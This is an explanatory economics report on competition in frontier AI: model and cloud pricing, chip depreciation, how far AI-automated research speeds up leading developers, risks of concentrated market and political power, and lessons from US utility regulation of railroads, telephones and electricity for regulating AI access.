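Prices for reasoning models in 2025 show how this works. OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for o1 when DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 at $0.55. OpenAI then launched the more capable o3 at $10. Buyers who didn't need the extra capability could pay far less, but OpenAI could still charge a high price for it, at least for a few months.

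Kshirsagar's description of the industry is also out of date. He portrays OpenAI as a junior partner of Microsoft and Anthropic as a junior partner of Amazon. Each now buys from several clouds, and both are among the twenty largest cloud providers. But the cloud companies still earn money from the two developers' spending and from their shares in them, so the gains may spread only to a slightly larger group.

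His worry about customers' data is plausible, though his examples are hypothetical. A cloud company can tell from a customer's bills that the customer's application is growing, without reading any queries. But it may still fail to copy the application, just as telephone companies failed in the 1990s to keep internet users inside their own services.

Kshirsagar himself names open-weight models as the main counterargument. A business that runs one on its own machines, or through a host of its choice, hides its queries from the model's developer and can switch hosts if prices rise. The heavy use of open-weight models on OpenRouter shows that they are practical for many programmers. They will protect other customers only as long as someone keeps paying to train models nearly as good as the best.

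### How long do AI chips last?

Kshirsagar's claim that a crash would leave little for newcomers to buy depends on his estimate that AI chips last one to three years. He reasons that better chips replace them and constant use wears them out. In his example, a data centre full of two-year-old Nvidia H100s would be nearly worthless after a crash in 2027.

Companies assume a longer life in their accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent, spread the cost of its servers over six years in its 2024 accounts, and Meta adopted five and a half years in 2025. These lifetimes may be too long for AI chips, because they cover all servers and because a longer life raises reported profits.

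Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent chips in Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI opened in 2024 and first filled with H100s. A leading developer still wanted to use a data centre that was about two years old, though chips were scarce at the time.

After a crash, owners would have less reason to replace old chips. Suppose a new chip earns $3 an hour, an old one earns $1, and each uses 20 cents of electricity an hour. While power and space are scarce, the owner will replace the old chip to earn more from the same spot. If a crash left plenty of empty spots, the owner could keep running the old chip profitably unless prices fell by more than four-fifths. A newcomer could also buy old chips cheaply and run open-weight models on them, but it would struggle to compete with companies that have newer hardware in training frontier models. Kshirsagar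 is therefore probably right about competition at the frontier and too pessimistic about the supply of cheap AI.

Other parts of a data centre last much longer than its chips. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu, so a failed company's buildings and existing power supply could be worth more to a buyer than its processors.

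## Could AI that does AI research let one firm pull away?

AI that does AI research could let one firm pull away if it keeps speeding up the leader's research and rivals can't quickly copy the results. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, a leading developer, and probably explains most of a recent doubling in the company's pace of improvement. But Anthropic's main rivals also use AI for research, and all of them need computing power to test ideas. The evidence from 2026 shows little sign that any firm is pulling away.

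### A product that helps build its successor

An AI model can write the code that trains its successor, run experiments and suggest new ones, whereas a tractor saves a farmer time but does not design the next tractor. Korinek and Vipra call this use of AI to improve AI an intelligence feedback loop. The developer with the best internal models makes faster progress on its next version, so its lead grows unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

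Computer chips are the closest earlier case, since better chips run better chip-design tools. Chipmaking did become concentrated. *The Intelligence Consolidation* (tmychow) reports that 26 manufacturers made a leading type of chip in the early 2000s and only three made its equivalent in 2020, but it attributes this to the rising cost of factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may differ from chips because it could take over a growing share of the research itself. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

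Suppose two developers normally improve their models by 1 point a month, and one is six months behind the other. Once a developer's model reaches 100 points, it doubles the speed of that developer's research, and the speed doubles again every six months after that.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| 12 | 136 | 112 | 24 |
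| 18 | 184 | 136 | 48 |

The follower reaches every score six months after the leader, so its lag in months never changes. The gap in points equals the leader's gain over the latest six months, so it grows while the leader is speeding up and would shrink if research slowed down. Measurements of lag in months, such as those for open-weight models, would therefore not show the gap in points widening.

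The lag itself would grow only if the leader gained some further advantage. For example, it might use its profits to outbid rivals for chips or stop releasing the models that followers learn from.

### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

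Chan and colleagues use a broader measure that covers research as well as code. They report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI and Google describe similar use in more general terms. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

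AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

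Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 64 percent of cases, a Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's. When the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

### How much faster the research goes

Staff surveys give the largest estimates of how much AI speeds up research, but they are the weakest evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its sample size and question framing. In METR's early 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

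Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree, tried to estimate the research speedup from the increase in code output. In a standard economic model, if code output rises by a factor of M and researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding, their total output rises by a factor of M^β. With eight times as much code and half their time spent coding, researchers become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The figure falls to about 2 if AI writes wordier code and helps most with routine work. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

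Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a company's research speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity rises. Kwa cites a formula in which a company's research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.8 times as fast.

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that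 AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than two times to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from training models on more chips, which AI research does not speed up. If better methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally in finding those methods, so a threefold gain requires a ninefold gain in labour. Allowing for lower estimates, the required gain in labour is about four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to around ten times because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

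Cotra's figure is several times Kwa's, partly because it is for a later date and partly because Cotra starts from the pace of progress, while Kwa starts from the amount of code. In their models, both assume that extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing power.

### What could hold the leader back

Computing power limits how much a developer gains from having better AI researchers. In Cotra's version, research speed is proportional to √(labour × compute). If AI makes the leader's researchers four times as productive, the leader works twice as fast as a rival that has the same chips and no help from AI. The rival could match that speed by quadrupling its chips, which is expensive but possible for a company like Google. The leader's AI researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

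Economists have also asked whether the loop could sustain itself once AI does all the research. The answer depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, AI efficiency doubles about r times, so the same chips can run correspondingly more AI researchers. Doubling the total again then takes twice as much new research.

| r | Growth in the AI workforce | Time the next doubling takes, compared with the last |
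|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times | 15 percent longer |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 13 percent shorter |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times | 46 percent shorter |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The gap in capability between a leader and a follower would widen if r were above 1 and narrow if it were below 1.

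The estimates of r come from limited data and leave out other obstacles. Chan and colleagues report that a runaway loop is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Whether they do is unsettled, because small experiments sometimes predict what will work at full scale. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, however many AI researchers a firm has. In another model they cite, fast enough automation of both software and hardware could overcome the limits set by tasks that AI can't yet do, but nobody has good data on which tasks those are. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start a self-sustaining loop, though newer systems are probably getting close.

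Ideas also leak from one developer to another. Trading firms can keep an advantage for years because their contracts may bar staff from joining a competitor for three years or more. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, prohibits such contracts, and tmychow argues that AI secrets therefore do not last long.

Yet Anthropic still seems to have secrets worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

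Rivals can automate their research too, and a head start does not guarantee a lasting lead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Ideas and money closed that gap quickly, but AI did much less of the research in those years, so rivals might not keep up with a leader that was advancing much faster.

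### Could one developer expand across the economy?

Leading developers hope to build artificial general intelligence, which Korinek and Vipra define as AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. They call this vision speculative but argue that economists should prepare for it, because if it came true, the market for models would be the entire economy. A developer with such a system could itself sell accounting, legal advice and engineering, instead of selling models to the firms that provide them. It could also favour some customers over others. OpenAI has already given Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and with it an advantage over their competitors.

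Anthropic expects that, if AI development becomes mostly automated, a company of 100 people could do the work of one with 10,000 or even 100,000. This would remove one of the usual limits on a firm's growth, the need to hire more people, but it would also make it easier for small competitors to enter if they can buy a good enough model.

Physical and legal limits would slow the expansion. If a new drug takes three years of laboratory research and seven years of trials, a company whose AI finished the research instantly would still wait seven years. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already encountered it because people there can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. AI research is relatively easy to speed up because an AI can quickly check whether a change works, whereas biology often depends on slow experiments.

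A dominant developer might not want to run every industry. Seed companies profited from modified seed without owning the farms. A single owner of the best model could similarly charge businesses for access and leave them to deal with staff, licences and customers. It could not charge nearly as much if a second developer had a comparable model, so the claim that one firm could take over the economy holds only if the research loop has already left rivals far behind.

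### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in the market for AGI would probably bring its owners an "unprecedented accumulation of power", reaching into politics and society. Railroad owners had political influence too, but they depended on thousands of workers who could strike, and on governments that had their own soldiers and officials. Owners of AI that can do most work would depend less on both.

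Chan and colleagues explain that courts, legislatures, rival companies and foreign states can restrain one another only while none is vastly more capable than the rest. They say an organisation with secret access to a much better model could use it to influence important officials or gain a decisive advantage in cyberattacks. As governments automate their work, anyone who tried to seize power would also need fewer people to cooperate.

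A company would still face serious obstacles. The government of the country where its data centres stand could seize them or cut off their electricity. An alliance between a company and a state is therefore more plausible than a company ruling alone. If several developers had similar models, each could help others detect or resist abuses, and Chan and colleagues count the spread of capabilities among the forces that could preserve checks on power. AI might also become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it could do most other work, which would give institutions time to respond.

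### What would show that the loop is working?

If automated research is compounding, the models that developers use internally should move further ahead of the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. But the gap could also widen because a developer holds a model back for longer safety tests or lacks the chips to serve customers.

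The gap between first and second place is more relevant to competition. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. If both figures were accurate, Anthropic would outpace the field each year by about half a year of progress at the old speed. But METR says the difference may instead exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

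Anthropic also appears to have close rivals. In June 2026 it argued that if one developer paused alone, the main result would be a new front-runner, which could hardly happen if the leader were far ahead.

Developers have begun to publish figures that might show a growing gap between them. In November 2026 OpenAI released a chart of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further on practice problems. Anthropic responded with its own chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curves are directly comparable only if both companies tested their models on the same text, and they leave out gains from later training.

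Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much research AI does and how the company divides its computing power. Similar figures from its rivals would help show whether they are speeding up as much. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that outsiders still depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. METR's assessment covered only one company.

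## How well did utility regulation work?

Utility regulation helped bring electricity and telephones to almost every American home, and it gave investors the confidence to fund the networks. It was worse at holding down costs, and it delayed some new services by years. When governments later loosened the rules, railroads and most of their customers gained, but electricity customers may have ended up paying more.

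### Duties, prices and licences

A regulated company usually had to serve everyone on equal and reasonable terms, a duty known as common carriage in businesses that moved goods or messages. It also had to file its prices with the regulator and charge every eligible customer the filed price. The law required prices to be just, reasonable and not "unduly discriminatory" (Joskow, 2007, *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*). A railroad that published a rate of $5 a ton for grain could not privately offer its largest shipper $4.

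Revenue from a farmhouse five miles from the nearest telephone line might never cover the cost of its wire, so regulators let companies recover the loss from other customers. American telephone regulators generally kept local and rural prices low and long-distance prices high. One argument for controlling entry is that a competitor could have undercut the long-distance price and left the farmhouses to the incumbent. A 1907 Wisconsin law, which other states copied, let the state commission require a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" before a company entered the market, according to the Cato Institute. The commission could also set prices and control additions to capacity. By 1920, more than two-thirds of the states had utility commissions.

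Governments sometimes went further and barred a network's owner from businesses that depended on the network, a rule called structural separation. A 1906 law prohibited railroads from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railroad that owned coal mines could deny freight cars to rival mines. The 1984 break-up of AT&T applied the same idea to telephones by separating the company's long-distance business from its local wires.

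### How a regulator set prices

Regulators set most utility prices by adding up a company's costs and allowing a profit on its capital, a method called rate-of-return regulation. Leaving out taxes and fees, the formula is:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (permitted return × capital)

Suppose an electricity company has $10 billion of plants and wires, and the regulator permits a return of 8 percent, or $800 million a year. Each year the company also spends $1.5 billion on fuel, wages and repairs, and its equipment loses $400 million in value. Its allowed revenue is the sum of these amounts, $2.7 billion. If it sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 13.5 cents. The regulator then decides how to divide the total among households, shops and factories.

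Capital was the hardest item to measure. Early regulators tried to estimate what a company's equipment was currently worth, and some companies sold assets back and forth at inflated prices to raise the figure. In 1923 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis proposed counting what the company had prudently spent on the equipment, minus depreciation. Most regulators had adopted this method by the end of the Second World War. Regulators could also refuse to let companies pass wasteful costs on to customers. Joskow's examples include baseball tickets for the chief executive's family.

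Prices then stayed fixed until the next review, which could be years away. If the company in the example cut its annual operating costs by $100 million, it would keep the saving until the regulator reset its prices. This delay gave companies a reason to be efficient, but it also let them choose when to ask for higher prices.

### Why regulated companies may buy too much equipment

The formula can reward a company for choosing a more expensive way to do something. Suppose investors would accept a return of 7 percent but the regulator permits 8. The company can hire extra repair crews for $5 million a year, or spend $100 million on new equipment that makes the crews unnecessary. Ignoring depreciation, the equipment costs $7 million a year in the return investors require, so the crews are cheaper. But customers would pay $8 million a year for the equipment, and the extra $1 million would go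 to the company's owners, who would earn nothing from hiring the crews.

Averch and Johnson (1962) formalized this in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*. Let K be the company's capital, r the return that investors require and s the permitted return. The regulator limits revenue minus wages to sK. After the company pays its investors rK, it can keep at most (s − r)K. It can raise that limit only by owning more capital, so it uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same output.

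In the model, lowering the permitted return (s) toward the cost of capital (r) makes the distortion worse. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, lists the belief that a lower return reduces the distortion among common misunderstandings. When s is only slightly above r, each dollar of capital brings in less profit, so the company wants more capital. If s equals r, the company earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to keep costs down. A regulator therefore has to weigh lower prices against greater waste.

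Averch and Johnson also showed that a company might expand into a second regulated market even at a loss, because its capital there would raise the total profit it could keep. It could drive out competitors whose costs were lower than its own. They thought the model helped explain the behaviour of telephone and telegraph companies.

The model assumes that regulators know almost nothing about a company's costs and pass those costs into prices without delay. Neither assumption was true, and Joskow reports that attempts to confirm the model with data had little success. There is better evidence that managers did not try very hard to cut costs.

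More recent evidence gives the theory some support. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) studied four decades of price reviews for America's major electricity and gas utilities. Regulators allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points higher than they probably required. When the gap was one point wider, a utility owned 3 to 4 percent more capital, or 2 to 4 percent in the paper's 2026 version. The paper estimates that excess returns cost customers about $7 billion a year, with a plausible range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of that is the excess return itself, and the extra equipment adds relatively little.

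Permitted returns rose quickly when interest rates rose but came down slowly when rates fell, partly because utilities waited longer to request a review when the existing return favoured them. Regulators often rounded the return to a whole number, although a fraction of a percentage point can be worth millions of dollars.

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) proposes that regulators stop allowing utilities to earn more than the return their shareholders require. That would probably save customers money even if it weakened the incentive to choose the cheapest equipment. But nobody can observe exactly what return shareholders require, and a regulator that guessed too low would discourage investment.

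### Did regulation lower electricity prices?

Economists mostly assumed that regulation lowered prices until Stigler and Friedland tested this in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962). States had adopted electricity regulation at different times, and about a third still had none in the early 1920s. Stigler and Friedland compared prices across states after allowing for income, the share of people living in cities, the price of fuel and the availability of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices were less than 5 percent lower in regulated states, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

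They concluded that regulators had little power. Customers could go elsewhere if a company charged too much, and investors could do the same if it earned too little, so even an unregulated monopoly could not raise its prices very far.

The small effect came from two errors. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, reran the calculation on the original data and explained them in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1, which made the estimated effect ten times smaller. They had also used logarithms to base 10 instead of natural logarithms, which shrank it by another factor of about 2.3. After correction, prices in regulated states were about 25% lower and output was more than 50% higher.

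The corrected difference was still not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with a large price cut or with none. A comparison of states at one date also cannot show why some of them chose regulation. If states with low prices were the first to regulate, regulation would appear to have caused a difference that already existed. The economist Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that prices had been lower in the states that regulated early, and that they rose afterwards.

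### Whom did regulators serve?

In 1971, Stigler argued instead that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose that each year a rule costs a million customers $5 each and earns one company $5 million. Few customers would spend a day fighting the rule to save $5, but the company can afford lawyers, campaign contributions and jobs for retired officials.

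According to Peltzman, William Jordan's 1972 survey of research on regulated industries found that regulation did little to restrain monopolies such as electricity companies, but usually raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, mainly in transport. The federal government began regulating trucking in 1935 and air fares in 1938, although neither industry was a natural monopoly. Joskow attributes the expansion of federal regulation in those years partly to companies seeking protection from competition.

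But the evidence for capture was weaker than the theory's influence suggests. One of Stigler's tests compared each state's weight limits for trucks with how much its farmers had invested in trucks. A legislature that cared only about the general good might also allow heavier trucks where farmers depended on them. Carrigan and Coglianese argue more broadly that his data did not rule out the public-interest explanation he was attacking. The mistaken electricity result had also helped persuade economists that regulators did little for customers.

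Electricity companies may have had another reason to want state regulation. Once a company had put up its wires, it could not take them elsewhere, so a city council could force its prices down until they barely covered its running costs. A state commission offered some protection against this, which might have encouraged companies to build more. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* concludes that any such benefit to investment was apparently smaller than the harm from regulatory capture.

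Later versions of the theory, including Peltzman's in 1976, allowed regulators to serve several groups at once. This fits the telephone industry better. Rural households paid less than it cost to serve them, and long-distance callers paid more. A commission working only for the telephone company would have had little reason to arrange this. Sitaraman argues that utility law had several purposes, and that people call it antimonopoly or capture depending on which one they notice. An exclusive territory could enrich a company while price controls kept its customers' bills below what an unregulated monopoly would have charged. Trucking customers had less to gain from regulation, because competition would have kept prices down anyway.

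### Railroads before and after 1980

Federal railroad regulation began slowly. An 1887 law created the Interstate Commerce Commission and required railroads to charge reasonable rates, but gave the commission little power. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could reject a rate as unreasonable but could not set a new one. Congress gave the commission the power to set maximum rates in 1906. Kshirsagar also writes that effective limits on the railroads came nearly two decades after the original law. By then a few financial groups controlled most of the track.

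By the 1970s the railroads were in trouble. In thirty years their share of the country's freight had fallen from 56 to 37.5 percent as trucks and other carriers took much of their traffic. They had too much track, much of it in poor condition. According to the National Academies, they were earning too little to reinvest, and the government had already rescued some of them. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 gave railroads much more freedom to set prices, sign private contracts with customers and close lines that lost money.

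Customers and railroads both did well. After inflation, average rates were 46 percent lower in 2025 than in 1981, according to the Association of American Railroads' *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?*. The association represents the industry, and its measure, revenue for each ton carried one mile, also falls when railroads carry more coal and grain over long distances. Independent assessments found improvements too, however. Brookings' *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* found that 25 years after the act, railroads' finances were sounder, rates were lower and service was faster and more reliable. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Barnekov and Kleit estimated the gains in efficiency at billions of dollars.

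Deregulation did not cause all of this. Railroads also saved money by running long trains of a single commodity and stacking containers two high, and they might have done some of that under the old rules. Their recovery also took time. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that they earned between 3.5 and 5.9 percent on their investment from 1980 to 1988, while the trucking and pipeline industries earned between 8 and 17 percent.

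Competition from trucks limited what most railroads could charge, which made it safer to remove price controls. A mine or grain elevator with only one railroad nearby had no such protection, so Congress let federal officials keep reviewing some rates.

### Opening electricity to competition

Electricity customers have benefited less from competition. In the 1990s many states let independent companies sell power, and some encouraged or required utilities to sell their power plants. Local wires stayed regulated. Independent companies' share of the country's electricity production rose from 1.6 percent in 1997 to almost 35 percent in 2012, according to Borenstein and Bushnell's *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (2015).

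Costs fell, with plants spending less on labour for the same output, and nuclear plants that left regulation produced about 10 percent more power. Regional grid operators, which have no plants or customers of their own, began to choose which plants should run. In research published by the Cato Institute, the economist Steve Cicala found that markets run this way raised the gains from trade between areas by upwards of 30 percent and cut by nearly 20 percent the extra cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle.

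Customers may not have received these savings. MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, matched utilities in deregulated states with similar ones elsewhere and followed them from 1994 to 2016. Generating costs fell in the deregulated states, but the gap between the retail price and the cost of generation grew by $15 per megawatt-hour between 2000 and 2016, equivalent to a 19 percent rise on 1999 prices. Generating companies accounted for about 60 percent of the increase. At busy times, only a few plants are near enough to meet an area's demand, so their owners can ask for high prices.

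Borenstein and Bushnell argue instead that changes in gas prices and technology affected electricity prices far more than the new rules did. Regulators base prices on average cost, including old debts for expensive plants, whereas a market bases them on the cost of power from the last plant needed, which usually burns natural gas. If a utility's average cost is 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and its gas plants can produce more for 3 cents, customers would prefer a market, as large industrial users did in the 1990s. If gas becomes so expensive that power from the last plant costs 9 cents, they would prefer regulation again.

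MacKay and Mercadal reply that gas prices fell in the later years of their data while the gap between prices and costs kept growing. But Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports that Bushnell observed that deregulated states look much like the others once California is left out. The efficiency gains are well established. It is less clear whether deregulation raised prices, though few studies have found that it lowered them.

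Some of the competition was also slow to arrive. Utilities transferred power plants to sister companies and then bought electricity from them under long contracts, so the same parent company still controlled both the buyer and the seller. The largest price increases came only after these arrangements ended.

### Where regulation did best

Near-universal service is regulation's clearest achievement. By 1970, about nine in ten American households had a telephone, and almost everyone had electricity. But regulated companies do not deserve all the credit. Only about one farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, and most of the rest got it after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives.

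Regulation also attracted investment. A power line lasts for decades and is worthless anywhere else, so investors needed some assurance that officials would not cut prices once it was built. The formula and the courts provided that assurance. *Performance-based Ratemaking*, an article in the industry trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, credits the system with keeping prices fairly stable and attracting "enormous amounts of capital".

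These successes came mostly in services that changed little. A kilowatt-hour in 1960 was the same product as one in 1930, so regulators could compare prices across years and companies. McNish argues that regulation suits products that differ little between suppliers, and assets that can be separated from the competitive parts of a business. When products differ, customers may value choice more than the savings from a single supplier.

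Regulators also needed costs they could measure and assign. They could easily check a fuel bill. But the same telephone wires carried local and long-distance calls, and Joskow explains that regulators could divide the shared cost almost however they liked to justify the prices they wanted. Regulators also needed trained staff, access to the company's accounts and some independence from politicians.

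Some governments tried to avoid detailed cost reviews by using a price cap. The regulator sets a starting price and lets it rise each year by inflation minus a productivity target, called X. If inflation is 3 percent and X is 2 percent, the price can rise by 1 percent, and the company keeps whatever it saves beyond the target. Regulators usually reset the price to match costs after about five years, so a saving made in the first year is worth much more to the company than the same saving in the fourth. One study of American telephone companies from 1986 to 1999 found that price caps led to more modern networks but not to lower household prices, while another found that prices fell. Companies could also save money by letting service get worse, so regulators had to monitor quality.

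The most expensive failures were delays to new services. Joskow cites estimates by the economist Jerry Hausman that regulators and courts delayed voice mail by five to seven years and mobile telephones by seven to ten. The cost to society was about $6 billion for voice mail and $30 billion for mobile telephones, in 1994 dollars. These losses did not appear on household bills because they were the value of services that did not yet exist.

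Rapid change also made the price formula inaccurate. Suppose a telephone company buys a mechanical switch for $100 million and the regulator spreads the cost over 25 years. After ten years the switch is still on the books at $60 million, even if electronic switches have made it worth only $10 million. A monopoly can recover the $50 million difference from its customers, but once they can move to a competitor with newer equipment, the regulator has to decide whether customers, shareholders or taxpayers will bear the loss. American regulators faced this problem with mechanical telephone switches, and again with costly nuclear plants when they opened electricity to competition.

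## Would utility regulation suit frontier AI?

Utility rules on access would suit the AI industry better than utility price controls. A regulator could check whether a cloud company or model developer offers its customers equal terms and warns them before cutting them off. Setting a fair price for a model that its developer will replace within months would be much harder. Any duty to serve customers would also have to let developers refuse dangerous ones.

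### What the advocates propose

Altman made his remark about intelligence becoming a utility in March 2026, at a conference run by the investment company BlackRock. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, he pictured people buying it "from us on a meter" and hoped to make it "too cheap to meter". He was describing how OpenAI would charge, and in the quoted remarks he did not ask for limits on its prices or a requirement to serve everyone. He had earlier said the government would probably end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", though OpenAI's executives later backed away from the idea of a federal guarantee. When Altman compared AI to electricity again in September 2026, *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* (Ridyard, 2026) pointed out that electricity comes with many regulations and safety rules.

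Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares general-purpose models to electric infrastructure and calls for similar regulation. Sitaraman asks which layers of the AI supply chain warrant regulation and which tools suit each. He notes that the businesses governments regulated as utilities usually sold something other businesses needed, and usually sold services, which customers can't resell to each other. If a railroad charged a mine $5 a ton and a farmer $3, the mine could not buy the farmer's cheaper transport. Competition was also weak, sometimes because of natural monopoly and sometimes because of network effects or the cost of switching suppliers.

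Besides controlling monopoly prices, lawmakers wanted companies to build nationwide networks, keep them reliable, serve everyone and not favour some businesses over others. Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI models are not a natural monopoly therefore affects which utility rules make sense, but doesn't settle whether any should apply. If several developers compete, a regulator has little reason to cap their prices, but losing access to one model can still ruin a startup that has built its product on it.

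Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate, because they consider the industry's basic structure stable. Their argument is more convincing for chips than for models, where the revenue leader changed within months in 2026. Cloud computing has a stable top three, but its HHI of about 1,360 is below the threshold for high concentration. The case for regulating those three companies rests more on their ownership of models, applications and shares in AI developers than on market concentration. In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen argues that regulators should pay more attention to another layer, the dominant providers' huge datasets, which are becoming infrastructure themselves.

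### Equal access

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a law against "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among similarly situated customers of AI models, with wording adapted from the 1934 law that governed telephone companies. Their law would cover prices, speed, reliability and access to new versions, but developers could still sell different levels of service at different prices.

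Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice before cutting its direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left for competing products. The sale to OpenAI then fell through.

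Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented this, but that is less certain than they suggest, because Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its chief competitor was not in a similar situation to its other customers. A duty to give, say, 90 days' notice would be easier to enforce and would have protected Windsurf's users without forcing Anthropic to supply a rival indefinitely.

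A regulator could check much of what the rule covers by opening accounts under different names, sending the same queries from each, and comparing prices, delays and failures. Quality would be harder to check, because a developer could secretly give some customers a cheaper version of a model. If the full version answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and the cheaper one 77 percent, an inspector would need to send about 3,000 questions from each account to detect the difference reliably.

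Equal access to cloud computing is harder to define. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion each with Google and Amazon, while a startup might rent ten chips for a month. The regulator would have to decide how large a discount the bigger customer deserves, based on what its long commitment saves the cloud company. Priority for scarce chips is easier to check, since a cloud company's records show which customers waited. Ramzanali and Rajan report that the Federal Trade Commission found one cloud company giving a startup lower priority in order to supply a large AI developer that was its partner.

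Narechania and Sitaraman want cloud companies to publish uniform prices, as railroads and telephone companies did. Published prices make favouritism easier to spot, but they can also weaken competition. A company that would cut its price by 20 percent to win one large customer has less reason to do so if its other customers can demand the same discount and its rivals can see it.

### Favouring one's own products

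Developers also compete with some of their customers. Suppose the model output that a typical coding assistant user needs costs the developer $20 a month to produce, and outside companies pay the developer $60 for it. The developer can sell its own assistant for $50 a month and make a profit, while an outside company that charges $50 loses money on the typical user, even if its software is better.

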